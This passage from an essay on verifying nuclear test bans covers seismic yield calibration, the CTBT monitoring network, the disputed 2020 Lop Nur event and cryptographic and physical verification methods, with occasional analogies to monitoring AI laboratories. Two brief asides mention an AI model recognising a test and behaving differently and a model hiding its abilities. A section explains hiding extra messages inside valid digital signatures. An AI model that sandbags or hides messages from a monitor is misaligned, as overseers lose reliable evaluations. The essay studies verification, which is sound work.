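The US government would not publish the yields of the five Soviet tests or of the joint one, even though Moscow already had them. The Natural Resources Defense Council and a lawyers' group sued for their release. According to testimony in the case, the Soviet deputy foreign minister said in July 1989 that his delegation had suggested publication and the Americans had refused. A former American ambassador to the talks replied that the two sides had never agreed to release the figures. The Energy Department called the evidence of Soviet consent hearsay and argued that it could not reveal what it knew about the Soviet position without disclosing confidential diplomacy. The judge found that if Moscow had already agreed, there was nothing left to negotiate. The case ended after the Soviet Union broke up, and it did not lead to the release of the yields.

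Confidentiality can make it easier for a host to hand over sensitive data, but this host was apparently willing to publish. The secrecy mainly affected American seismologists, who could have used the figures to test the government's claims. In December 1991 Sykes was still relying on a newspaper for the cable readings.

Soviet scientists also published yields from their own tests. In 1989 Mikhailov and two co-authors published an article in *Atomnaya Energiya* on 96 underground explosions at the Kazakhstan site between 1961 and 1972. Outsiders could use the article to calibrate the site, but not to check whether the Soviet Union had obeyed the treaty's limit, because all the tests predated the treaty.

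They could also check it against seismic records. An array in Norway had recorded four of the larger explosions, and *NORSAR P-wave detection and yield estimation of selected Semipalatinsk explosions* (Ringdal, 1989) compared its readings with the published yields. The table uses Ringdal's fitted lines to convert the magnitudes back into kilotons.

| Date | Published yield | From Lg waves | From P waves |
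|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 1969 | 125 | 131 | 127 |
| 25 April 1971 | 90 | 83 | 103 |
| 2 November 1972 | 165 | 159 | 181 |
| 10 December 1972 | 140 | 150 | 109 |

The yields estimated from Lg waves are within 8% of the published yields, but the P-wave estimate for the last explosion is off by 22%. Ringdal cautions that four explosions are too few for a firm conclusion. He also fitted the lines to the Soviet figures, so the match shows only that the yields are in the right proportion to one another. The fit would have been just as good if every published yield had been halved.

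Sykes tested the absolute size of the published yields. He drew a curve from explosions of known yield elsewhere in the world, correcting for the rock and leaving out the Soviet figures. The three largest explosions in the article fell very close to the curve, and he concluded that the published yields must be nearly correct. To deceive him, a host would have had to anticipate foreign seismologists' corrections and invent yields to fit them.

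### Tests without visitors

A monitor can learn little from a joint test about the host's honesty on other occasions. The host knows that visitors will be watching, picks the bomb, and has a strong incentive to stay under the limit that day. The lasting value of a joint test is in calibrating seismic estimates of yield, because the rock beneath Kazakhstan transmits waves the same way whether or not Americans are there. Seismologists could therefore apply what they learned in September 1988 to tests that no foreigner had attended, including past ones. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence listed calibration with on-site measurements among the reasons that American experts had lowered their yield estimates for earlier Soviet tests. A monitor could less safely assume that an AI model able to recognise a test would produce its next result in the same way.

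The calibration has limits even for rock. Sykes found that P waves from the north-eastern part of the main Kazakhstan testing area were weaker than those from the south-west, and Ringdal and a colleague had put the difference at about 0.15 magnitude units. On Sykes's curve, an analyst who ignored this difference could misjudge the yield by a factor of about 1.5. The Soviet Union's Arctic site at Novaya Zemlya would have needed its own calibration. No calibration helps if the host muffles the seismic waves by exploding its bomb in a large cavity.

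The protocol that Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed in June 1990 dealt with these gaps by letting the monitor attend the larger tests. *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1974) includes the protocol's text. The host had to announce each such test at least 200 days ahead, and the monitor then had 20 days to choose its checks:

- Above a planned yield of 35 kilotons, it could inspect the site, take samples of rock and watch the host lower the bomb into the ground.
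- Above 50 kilotons, it could measure the yield with cables, and also with its own seismometers at three stations on the host's territory.
- If the host held fewer than two tests above 50 kilotons in any of the first five years, the monitor could use cables at two of that year's largest tests anyway.

These triggers depended on the host's declared yield. If a host had declared 34 kilotons for a 200-kiloton bomb to keep inspectors away, seismometers abroad would almost certainly have shown at least 100 kilotons and exposed the lie, even with an uncertainty of a factor of two. To hide a 300-kiloton test, the host would now have had to muffle it to about 35 kilotons, a reduction by a factor of nearly nine. Previously, halving it would have brought it down to the limit. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence estimated that digging a large enough cavity would take years and cost hundreds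 of millions of dollars, with a risk of discovery throughout.

Much of the protocol's detail was meant to stop the host from distorting the cable's measurements. The container with the bomb could be no more than 12 metres long and three metres wide in a standard test. The axis of the satellite hole had to be about 11 metres from that of the bomb's hole. Inspectors could measure the outside of the container, then watch it until workers had filled the hole around it, so the host could not swap it. If the host wanted an unusual arrangement, the monitor could demand a standard test nearby for comparison.

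Other rules protected the host. The inspectors could not look inside the container. The bomb's electromagnetic pulse can reveal much about its design, so the Americans built their recorders to avoid capturing it. The protocol also required the use of devices that would prevent such leaks. The host received a copy of the inspectors' data on the rock and the holes, and of everything they recorded at the seismic stations. American officials could escort Soviet visitors at all times, restrict their travel, and search their equipment, luggage and mail. The committee still expected Soviet intelligence to exploit the visits, and complained that the government had not completed a full assessment of the risks.

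American inspectors never used these rights at a Soviet test, because the Soviet Union held its last one at Novaya Zemlya on 24 October 1990, seven weeks before the treaty came into force.

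## The International Monitoring System and its shared seismic data

The 1990 protocol's cables and visits suited a treaty under which the host announced its explosions in advance. A country violating a complete ban would give no such notice, so monitors need instruments that run continuously. Because any member of the CTBT might break it, negotiators created a network that covers the world and sends every member the same data.

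### Trials before the treaty

When formal negotiations on the CTBT began in 1994, seismologists had been working on its network for almost eighteen years. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva accepted a Swedish proposal for a Group of Scientific Experts, with members from East and West, to work out how countries could exchange seismic data. The diplomats themselves would decide whether the exchange was good enough to police a ban, and this division of work probably helped the group survive the worst years of the dispute over Soviet tests. The group's scientific secretary, Frode Ringdal, also compared the published Soviet yields with Norwegian recordings.

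The group ran three worldwide trials:

| Dates | Size | What the stations sent | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 1984 | 75 stations in 37 countries | Arrival times and heights of waves, over weather-service circuits | The exchange worked, but analysts could not match many arrivals to an event |
| April–June 1991 | 60 stations in 34 countries | Recordings of the waves as well | Reconciling the results of several data centres took too much work |
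| From January 1995 | More than 40 stations sending continuously, others on request | Continuous recordings | A single centre could produce a daily bulletin |

In the first trial, each country's analysts chose which seismic arrivals to report. A government could leave out an inconvenient one, and other countries had no recording to check. Countries exchanged recordings in 1991, which reduced this problem, but four data centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington, analysed the data separately and then had to agree on the results. The group decided that one centre should do the work and give all its data to every participant. During the third trial, the stations recorded the last French and Chinese nuclear tests. Much the same design was written into the treaty in 1996.

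The negotiators of the 1990s knew from trials how a real network performed, whereas those of 1963 had argued about "black boxes" that nobody had tried out. But the trials included only willing participants, so they could not show how well the network would work if a government falsified its data.

### From a seismometer to a capital

The finished network will have 337 facilities. By February 2026, 307 of them were operating and certified by the CTBTO, the Vienna-based organisation that runs the network (CTBTO, 2026). The plan includes 50 primary seismic stations, which send data continuously, and 120 auxiliary ones, which send data when the CTBTO requests it. Other stations detect sound in the oceans and the atmosphere or sample the air for radioactive material.

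One of the primary stations is at Makanchi in eastern Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur. Its readings reach a foreign capital in seven steps:

1. Kazakh staff maintain the station, which is an array, meaning a group of seismometers spread over a few kilometres.
2. The instruments are in locked enclosures, with switches that register when someone opens a door or an equipment case.
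3. A sealed device turns the ground motion into numbers and adds the time. It packs a few seconds of readings into a data frame, together with the state of the alarms, and signs the frame.
4. The frame travels to Vienna over a dedicated communications link, normally within minutes.
5. The data centre's computers check the signature and reject a frame that fails.
6. Programs search the data for seismic waves, and analysts check the results and issue a bulletin of events.
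7. Member states receive the bulletin and can download the raw recordings.

An intruder who opens a case cannot delete the alarm from the message, because the device signs the alarm along with the readings. The signed readings remain legible, so the host can see exactly what leaves its territory. Gustavus Simmons, an American mathematician, had worked on this problem of producing data that both sides could trust.

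Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020, using waveform cross-correlation*, explains how the centre finds events. For each station, a program continually calculates

ratio = average wave height in a short window / average wave height in a long window

When a wave arrives, the short-term average jumps while the long-term one barely moves. The program reports an arrival if the ratio of the short-term average to the long-term one passes a set threshold. Combining the recordings from an array of *n* seismometers suppresses noise, so the array can detect waves up to √*n* times weaker than a single instrument can. With sixteen seismometers, that is up to four times weaker, although real arrays achieve less.

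Another program looks for a place and time that would explain arrivals at several stations. The reviewed bulletin normally leaves out any tremor recorded by fewer than three primary stations. The bulletin lists more than 5,000 events from 2003 to 2025 in a large region around Lop Nur. Kitov estimates that it is complete only above about magnitude 4.0, and that it is missing many smaller events that stations recorded.

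The bulletin gives an event's time, place and magnitude, but the organisation does not declare that a member has tested a bomb. Under the treaty's protocol, the member states make the final judgement on the nature of an event (Osugi 2026, *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*). The protocol also makes no provision for the centre to calculate yields. An organisation that accused its own members would soon be fighting with them over its budget, its staff and access to their stations. Governments also have satellites and spies whose findings they would not share with a staff drawn from rival states. The drawback is that when two members disagree about an event, the organisation has no authority to decide between them.

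### False and missing records

A host with enough skill and patience might defeat the alarms and feed a false signal into the equipment, which would then sign it. But the false signal would also have to be consistent with the recordings from neighbouring stations. Suppose the host replays last Tuesday's recording to hide today's explosion. Earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more happen several times a day worldwide, and sensitive stations thousands of kilometres away record many of them. The replayed recording would contain last Tuesday's earthquakes instead of today's, so it would not match what stations across the border recorded today. A better forger would remove only the explosion's waves, but dozens of stations that the host does not control would also record a large explosion.

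This protection weakens as explosions get smaller. More than 20 of the network's seismic stations recorded North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, which had a magnitude of 4.1. But almost all of the later tremors at the same site have been below magnitude 3, and only two stations, one in Russia and one in South Korea, could detect them, according to *Distinguishing the aftershock sequences of the DPRK5 and DPRK6 underground nuclear tests* (2021). If one of those stations had failed or its host had tampered with it, only one recording would have been left, with nothing in the network to compare it with.

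A host can also stop sending data. After an explosion at a Russian naval testing range killed five nuclear workers on 8 August 2019, the two nearest Russian monitoring stations went offline within days, and two more soon followed. Russia replied that the accident was none of the organisation's business and that sharing radiation data was voluntary (VOA (2019)). The CTBT is not in force, so Moscow had a legal argument. A representative of the organisation attributed the first two failures to the connection, and by 20 August two stations were sending their missing readings, as TASS reported. Outsiders could see the gap in the data but could not tell whether it was caused by a technical fault or a deliberate decision.

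### The Chinese stations

China signed the CTBT on the day it opened for signature in September 1996, but data from its key stations began to reach Vienna only on 1 January 2014, more than seventeen years later (UNRCPD's *Chinese monitoring stations now sending data* (2014)). According to the CTBTO, this followed a visit to China by the organisation's head, Lassina Zerbo, and training for Chinese station managers.

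The data later stopped for more than a year and resumed in August 2019. In its compliance report, quoted by The Washington Times (2020), the State Department acknowledged "other, more plausible explanations" for the missing data but would not rule out a more troubling one. Business Insider India's *The US accuses China of conducting nuclear tests after blaming it for the Covid-19 pandemic* reported that when an earlier version of the charge appeared in April 2020, a CTBTO spokesperson replied that there had been no interruptions from the five Chinese stations. The two statements are compatible if the spokesperson meant the months since August 2019.

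The gap looked worse because the State Department's 2019 compliance report said China "probably" carried out several weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018, and the stations sent no data for part of that year. But China could have hidden little by withholding their data. The nearest Chinese primary station to Lop Nur is at Lanzhou, roughly 1,400 kilometres away. That is about twice as far as Makanchi, in Kazakhstan, which China doesn't control. A Chinese test large enough for Lanzhou to record clearly would probably have shown up at Makanchi too.

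Relations have since improved. In October 2025 China began the approval process for two auxiliary seismic stations, and the organisation's current head, Robert Floyd, praised China for this (Global Times (2025)). Less than four months later, the United States accused China of a secret test.

### The accusation of February 2026

Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on 6 February 2026 that China had carried out a nuclear test with an explosive yield on 22 June 2020. He said China was also preparing tests with planned yields in the hundreds of tonnes, and had hidden its explosions by *decoupling*, which means detonating a bomb in a large cavity to muffle its seismic waves. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, this was the first time the United States had directly accused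 China of violating its obligations as a signatory of the CTBT.

Floyd replied the same day that the network could detect nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, and that it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on that date. Later, more detailed analysis had not changed this finding. China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own testing, which President Trump had announced in October 2025. According to the ministry, a Chinese ambassador cited Floyd's statement as full proof that the accusation was false. The statement did not prove this, because a network that can reliably identify only explosions above 500 tonnes provides little evidence against one of ten tonnes.

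On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave more details at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank. The Makanchi station had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 09:18 Greenwich time, and he located it at the Lop Nur test site. Al Arabiya English's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reported that he saw very little chance it was anything but "a singular explosion". He would not estimate its true size or tell a reporter whether the government had evidence beyond the seismic readings (NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026)).

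In a second statement that day, Floyd said the network had detected two very small events at 09:18, 12 seconds apart and far below 500 tonnes, but that the data alone could not establish their cause with confidence. Osugi finds it unclear why Floyd had not mentioned them eleven days earlier. A likely reason is that they were too weak for the bulletin, and analysts knew where to look in the raw recordings only after Yeaw gave an exact time. The two statements are consistent, since the first was about events that looked like a nuclear test. But the first seemed to clear Beijing, which Floyd could have avoided by adding that smaller explosions might go unnoticed.

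### One station's recording

Because the raw data were available to other members, seismologists outside the two governments could examine the signal. NORSAR, the Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, published its findings on 19 February. It too found a small signal from the Lop Nur region at 09:18, but could neither confirm nor refute that a nuclear test had taken place.

| | US State Department | CTBTO | NORSAR |
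|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | One explosion | Two events, 12 seconds apart | A weak signal, mainly from one station |
| Where | Lop Nur test site | Two points outside the site | Lop Nur region, exact place uncertain |
| Apparent size | About 10 tonnes | Far below 500 tonnes | 3–15 tonnes |
| Cause | Nuclear test | Unknown | Explosion or small earthquake |

The estimates of apparent size agree fairly well. On the curve that Sykes published for the Soviet site in Kazakhstan, a magnitude of 2.75 gives

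log₁₀(yield) = (2.75 − 4.48) / 0.79 = −2.19

which is about 0.0065 kilotons, or 6.5 tonnes. This is only a rough check, because the curve is for another site and for much larger explosions. NORSAR's range of 3 to 15 tonnes is also wider than it may look. The upper figure is five times the lower one, yet on Sykes's curve the two are only about 0.55 magnitude units apart.

The location is less certain. P waves travel through the uppermost mantle at about 8 kilometres a second and S waves at about 4.6, so at a station 720 kilometres away the P waves arrive after 90 seconds and the S waves about 67 seconds later. A seismologist can calculate the distance from this interval, and an array gives the waves' direction. But an error of five degrees in the direction would move the estimated location sideways by more than 60 kilometres.

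The coordinates in Floyd's second statement put the two events about 59 kilometres apart, and Osugi notes that both are more than 100 kilometres from the test site. If accurate, the coordinates would rule out both the test site and a single explosion, but they probably are not that accurate, since NORSAR warned that the position could not be tightly constrained. They are therefore weak evidence for China, as Yeaw's placement of the event at the test site is for the United States.

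The best evidence for an explosion is the type of seismic waves recorded. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions and produces mainly P waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces strong S waves. NORSAR found that the P waves at Makanchi were strong compared with the S waves, which would fit an explosion. It added that natural earthquakes can show the same pattern, especially when the evidence comes from only one good station.

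Seismologists have used this comparison successfully in North Korea. *Discrimination of the DPRK underground explosions and their aftershocks* (2017) reports that, at the South Korean station, each of six later tremors had a probability above 99.996% of not belonging with the nuclear explosions. Seismologists could compare the tremors with several known explosions at the same site, recorded by the same instruments. The result applies only to tremors that followed the tests, not to ordinary earthquakes in the area.

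Seismologists could make a similar comparison for a larger event near the Lop Nur test site, a magnitude 4.8 tremor on 27 February 2022. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (2022) reports that the tremor's waves looked more like those of earlier earthquakes in the region than those of past nuclear tests. Natural earthquakes clearly occur near the site. The tremor's magnitude was about two units higher than that of the 2020 event, so its waves were roughly 100 times as high, and stations in many countries recorded them.

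Analysts disagree about what the 12-second interval means. The German institute SWP, in *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), treats it as a sign of an explosion followed by the collapse of the cavity, and thinks the pattern fits neither an earthquake nor a typical mining blast. But Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) notes that earthquakes can also come in such pairs. Christopher Wright, an independent nuclear analyst, told the magazine that a chemical explosion of a few tonnes could have produced the signal. He saw nothing to show that it had to come from an explosion, a nuclear device or the test site.

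Kitov, who has long worked on the Vienna centre's methods, searched for events missing from the bulletin. His program takes the recording of a known event and looks for weaker signals with the same shape, which can lower the detection threshold by a factor of ten. For 21 to 23 June 2020, the bulletin listed one event in the region, a magnitude 3.9 tremor too strong and too far from the test site to be the alleged test. Kitov's program found 30 events over the same period, 12 of them on 22 June. No analyst had reviewed them, so some may be false.

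Twenty of the 30 took place between 06:00 and 15:00, and Kitov suspects that most came from mining and other industry. The event at 09:18 also falls in those hours, which makes an industrial blast somewhat more plausible, though a crew testing a nuclear weapon would probably work in the daytime too. Kitov did not know the exact time that Yeaw later gave, and his article does not match any of the 12 events to that time.

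### How much a cavity could hide

If the event was a nuclear explosion in a cavity, its true yield was the apparent yield times the factor by which the cavity weakened the waves. The table shows the results of applying several published factors to NORSAR's estimate.

| Where the explosion took place | Factor | True yield |
|---|---|---|
| Solid rock, no cavity | 1 | 3–15 tonnes |
| Long, tunnel-like cavity | 5–10 | 15–150 tonnes |
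| Large cavity in hard rock | 20–40 | 60–600 tonnes |
| Large cavity in salt | 70 | 210–1,050 tonnes |

The factors for salt and hard rock come from a 2012 report by the US National Academies, which Liang cites, and the one for tunnels comes from Kitov. The right row depends on the geology. Liang notes that China carried out its tests at Lop Nur in granite and other rock, so the factor of 70 for salt probably does not apply there. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, do call the site suitable for decoupling because it is built into a salt lake.

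Kitov estimates that a one-kiloton explosion would need a cavity with a radius of about 20 metres. Since the volume needed is roughly proportional to the yield, a 300-tonne explosion would need a radius of about 13 metres. Digging this smaller cavity would still mean removing some 10,000 cubic metres of rock without attracting attention. In hard rock, radioactive gas might also leak through cracks. The Soviet Union once hid the seismic waves of a decoupled test from foreign stations, but it used a cavity in salt.

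SWP multiplies the American estimate of 10 tonnes by 20 to 40 and gets a yield of 200 to 400 tonnes. It then argues that an explosion this large was probably nuclear, since permitted weapons experiments with chemical explosives are smaller. This argument is circular, because the only reason to multiply by 20 to 40 is the assumption that China set off a bomb in a cavity to hide it. Without that assumption, the explosion, if there was one, was about as powerful as a modest quarry blast. SWP itself considers the evidence inconclusive, although it takes the American accusation seriously.

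Its better argument concerns China's motive for testing. China has announced 45 nuclear tests, compared with 1,054 by the United States and 715 by the Soviet Union, and it is quickly enlarging its arsenal. Its designers would learn more from a small test than American designers would. The National Academies thought that explosions below 100 tonnes could be useful for safety tests and simple low-yield weapons, and larger ones for improving designs. This motive makes a secret test more plausible, but it does not establish that a particular tremor was a test.

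### Evidence outside the network

Several kinds of evidence might settle the cause, but none was public by late 2026. Radioactive gas could show that an explosion was nuclear, as it did after North Korea's first test, when a station in Canada detected xenon. Osugi found no announcement of such a detection for June 2020, but a well-sealed test may leak nothing, so the lack of gas is only weak evidence against a nuclear test. Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of one tunnel area at Lop Nur from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They note that the site is large and that a test may leave no visible trace.

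American intelligence agencies reportedly believe that China carried out a series of very small nuclear tests (UNITED24 Media, citing The Washington Post). If the agencies have intercepted messages or better recordings, publishing that evidence could reveal how they obtained it. American negotiators in the SALT talks similarly refused to tell the Soviets which telemetry readings Washington needed.

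China probably has the most useful seismic records. The China Earthquake Administration runs a large network of seismometers, and the geophysicist Paul Richards told Science that its data could settle the matter. Several stations close to the source could fix the location and depth to within a few kilometres. An event away from the test site, or ten kilometres deep, could not be a test at Lop Nur. China has not released such recordings. SWP counts Beijing's failure to offer a convincing explanation against it, and notes that China and Russia also declined a Biden administration invitation to observe the Nevada site. But Coe and Vaynman's argument about Iraq applies here. A government that keeps its test site secret for other reasons might refuse even if it had nothing to hide about the event.

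If the CTBT were in force, the United States could ask China for clarification and then request an on-site inspection, which at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council would have to approve. Inspectors could look for cavities with gravity measurements and artificial seismic waves, and sample the soil and air. They would first need to know where to look, because the treaty limits an inspection area to 1,000 square kilometres and 50 kilometres in any direction. That area could not include both of the points that Floyd gave, let alone the test site as well. By 2026 the short-lived radioactive gases from a 2020 explosion would also have decayed. No country can request an inspection until nine more states, including China and the United States, ratify the treaty.

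### Agreement about the recording, not its cause

The shared data settled part of the dispute. A seismic event occurred in the Lop Nur region at 09:18 on 22 June 2020, and the station at Makanchi recorded weak waves from it. Nobody has to trust Washington or Beijing on that, because the recording came from a third country and was available to others long before the accusation. In its published denials, China rejects the American conclusion but does not claim that the recording is false. In the 1980s, by contrast, the US government kept its yield curve secret, and outsiders had to work out why its estimates were too high.

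The data did not show whether the event was an explosion, and even proof of an explosion would not have shown that it was nuclear. On those points, each side's belief still depends mostly on its previous opinion. Suppose, for illustration, that a signal like the one at Makanchi is three times as likely to come from an explosion as from an earthquake. An official who began with a 5% suspicion of an explosion would end at 14%, and one who began at 60% would end at 82%. Similarly, two governments with the same complete transcript of an AI test might agree on every word the model produced and still disagree about whether it had hidden some of its abilities.

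More calibration could make signals like this one easier to interpret. On 30 September 2026 the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off conventional explosives underground to improve its detection of small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026). Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026) reports that the explosion took place in a tunnel and imitated a decoupled test. To apply the results to Lop Nur, American scientists will have to allow for differences in rock like those that misled their predecessors about Soviet tests.

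## Instruments that prove a result without revealing secrets

A rival's warhead store or AI laboratory has no neutral station like Makanchi inside it, so a monitor has to rely on an instrument that the host could tamper with, and the host has to admit an instrument that could be used to spy. In the 1970s, engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, worked on a simple version of this problem. They wanted a seismometer that the United States could bury in Soviet soil to monitor a test ban, and that both governments would trust.

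### Signing a seismometer's readings

*The Use of Public Key Cryptography in Communication System Design* (Adleman and Rivest, 1978) explains that the engineers apparently knew how to make the buried instrument tamperproof. The weak point was the transmission, because Soviet officials could have replaced the real readings with false ones showing quiet ground while they tested a bomb.

Encryption would have prevented forged readings. If only the instrument and the American government had the secret key, nobody else could have written a message that decrypted into sensible readings. But Soviet officials could not have read the messages either, so they could not have checked that the American device on their territory was sending home only data about ground motion.

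Giving Soviet officials the key would have brought back the original problem, because with ordinary encryption anyone who can read a message can also write one. The United States could have handed over each month's key when the month ended, but Soviet officials would have discovered any spying up to a month late. That delay was apparently unacceptable, and more frequent handovers would have made the keys too hard to manage safely.

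Public-key cryptography, the basis of digital signatures, was new at the time. It lets the instrument encrypt messages with a secret key while both governments hold the public key that decrypts them. Soviet officials could therefore read every message before it left the country without being able to forge one.

Gustavus Simmons, who led much of this work at Sandia, gives an example in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (1985). The instrument adds 16 zeros to a 48-digit binary reading and encrypts all 64 digits together. The monitor decrypts the message and accepts it only if it ends in 16 zeros. A forger without the secret key can only guess, with one chance in 65,536 (2¹⁶) of passing. Sandia later recommended public-key methods for the CTBT's network too, in *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*.

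This arrangement would have convinced the United States but not necessarily anyone else, because the Americans would have installed the secret key and could have used a copy to forge the recording of a Soviet explosion. In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, Simmons proposed chaining two or more signing systems together. If each government supplies one, a forger needs the secret keys of both. Each government has to trust only the system it supplied, and an outside arbiter can also rely on the record.

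Simmons called this a complete technical solution, but he assumed that the sensor worked and that the only danger was someone manipulating its data. His system addresses only one of the four questions a rival needs answered about a test: whether anyone altered the record. It cannot show that the sensor was in the right place or that the measurement was sound.

### A message hidden in a signature

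Simmons recalled in *The history of subliminal channels* (1998) that in 1978 the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. As ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) describes the plan, trucks would move 100 missiles among the silos, and a sealed unit in each silo would answer "missile" or "no missile". A Soviet-built module would add a cryptographic code to prove the answer was genuine. Only the Americans would know which unit was in which silo. A reader of the blog doubted parts of this account, because SALT II set no such limit on Minuteman missiles, and suggested that Simmons had confused them with the later MX.

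Simmons realised that the Soviet module could send more than the agreed answer. It could have two secret keys, designed so that the same public key decrypts messages from either. The Americans would decrypt the message, find the text they expected, and let it through. The Soviet Union, which knows both secret keys, could work out which one the module had used and so receive one extra binary digit, or bit. Ten bits are enough to identify one silo among 1,000, and two would narrow the search to 250.

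Later signature schemes left much more room for hidden messages. In a scheme by the cryptographer Taher Elgamal, the signer chooses a fresh random number *r* for each message *m* and calculates two numbers, *x* and *y*, which form the signature:

*x* = *ω*^*r* (mod *p*)

*m* = *ux* + *ry* (mod *p* − 1)

The numbers *p* and *ω* are public, *u* is the signer's secret key, and "mod" means taking the remainder after division. With the small example values *p* = 23, *ω* = 5, *u* = 3, *m* = 10 and *r* = 7, the signature is *x* = 17 and *y* = 13. Anyone can check it with a public key calculated from *u*. But someone who knows *u* can solve the second equation for *r* and get 7. If the instrument chose 7 to carry a message, rather than at random, the monitor can read that message, while the host sees an ordinary valid signature.

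Real signatures use much larger numbers, and by 1998 the popular schemes could hide a couple of hundred bits in each signature. According to ScienceBlogs, the National Security Agency accepted that Simmons's attack on the silo plan worked in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent. One way to prevent it is to use a scheme in which each message has only one valid signature, so that the instrument can't send a signal through its choice of signature. The silo plan was dropped because of its cost.

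### Information barriers

Monitoring a warhead is harder than monitoring the ground because the readings themselves are secret. In 1989 the Soviet Union let independent American scientists measure the gamma rays from one of its nuclear weapons during the Black Sea Experiment. The resulting publications probably contain the most precise public information about how a real nuclear weapon is built, according to *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026).

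An information barrier keeps sensitive readings inside the equipment and displays only an agreed answer. Britain and Norway began building one together in 2007. Their device measures gamma rays from plutonium and shows whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240, which is high in weapons material, exceeds a threshold. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), a paper by the two countries, reports that the team tested the device on samples of hundreds of grams of plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, then improved the analysis and tested it again on standard samples in 2014. Norway has no nuclear weapons, so the designers could not use any information that might help someone build one.

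The barrier worked in the laboratory, but an exercise in 2010 had shown that monitors need other information too. Norwegians played inspectors at a British weapons establishment, where their hosts would not say how the warhead containers were built or provide plans of the building. So the inspectors could not judge whether the hosts could fool a radiation detector there, and they left without a suitable inspection plan.

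The host also needs assurance that the instrument will reveal nothing beyond the agreed answer, which arms control specialists call *certification*. The monitor needs *authentication*, or assurance that the answer comes from the agreed instrument and reflects the object inside. Each side wants to be the last to examine the equipment in private, because whoever examines it last could alter it. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, propose a way around this:

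1. Both sides design the instrument together.
2. The host builds or receives several identical copies and certifies all of them.
3. The monitor chooses one copy at random for the inspection and at least one other to take home.
4. The monitor dismantles the copy it took home and compares it with the design.
5. Both sides test the chosen instrument on the host's premises.
6. They use it to measure the warhead.

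Suppose the host makes ten copies and rigs some of them to show "warhead" whatever is inside. The host succeeds only if the monitor happens to use a rigged copy and every copy it takes home is good. If the monitor takes one copy home, the host does best by rigging five, which gives it a 28% chance of success. If the monitor takes three home, the host does best by rigging two, and its chance falls to 13%.

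These odds assume that the monitor can recognise a rigged copy by dismantling it. That may be impossible if the copy contains modern chips, whose millions of components are too small for X-ray imaging. The on-site test is also difficult because it requires kilograms of plutonium or uranium that the host supplies and could recognise.

People can cause difficulties too. In a joint American and British exercise in 2010 and 2011, friction developed because the monitoring team had not expected to have to justify its authentication checks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*.

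### Comparing warheads without learning their design

A plutonium threshold can also let a fake through, because a mere lump of weapons-grade plutonium would pass. Physicists have therefore developed ways to compare a whole object with a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. The monitor might take this reference warhead from a missile on duty, chosen during an unannounced visit to a missile base, because the host would have little reason to keep a dummy there.

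A team at Princeton adapted the *zero-knowledge proof* from cryptography, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The team's method fires neutrons through an object at a row of detectors, which are tubes of gel in which neutrons create bubbles. Without an object in the way, each detector would collect about 1,200 bubbles. Suppose the genuine warhead lets through enough neutrons to make 500 bubbles in one detector and 800 in the next. The host secretly preloads those detectors with 700 and 400 bubbles. After the measurement, both contain about 1,200, which the monitor could have predicted. If a fake lets through more or fewer neutrons, the counts differ from 1,200.

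The host could cheat by preparing preloads that match its fakes. To prevent this, the monitor decides at random which set of detectors goes with which object, including the reference warhead. If the host presents nine fakes alongside one genuine warhead, the chance that the sets match is one in ten. If the measurement also has a 10% chance of missing a mismatch, the host escapes detection 19% of the time. Two independent rounds would reduce that to under 4%. A host that cheats also risks exposing its secrets, because a row that isn't flat contains information about the objects.

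*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) reports tests of the method on patterns of aluminium and steel cubes. When the inspected pattern matched the reference, the seven detectors showed only random scatter around the expected count. The method clearly detected when a pattern was reversed from left to right, or when one steel cube was added or removed. Replacing one steel cube with aluminium was harder to detect. An identical object would have a 1.3% chance of producing that result, so whether it counted as a fake would depend on the threshold the two sides had agreed.

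Fast neutrons of this kind can't easily distinguish weapons-grade plutonium from a less useful mix of isotopes. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) addressed this with gamma rays, which each isotope absorbs at characteristic energies. The beam passes through the warhead and then through a foil whose thickness only the host knows. The monitor sees their combined effect and can't separate the two, but can compare one warhead with another by using the same foil for both.

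Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2017), in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, used depleted uranium plates to represent the warhead and lead to represent a fake. They expressed the difference between two measurements, *T*₁ and *T*₂, as a multiple of its uncertainty:

discrepancy = (*T*₁ − *T*₂) / √(*δ*₁² + *δ*₂²)

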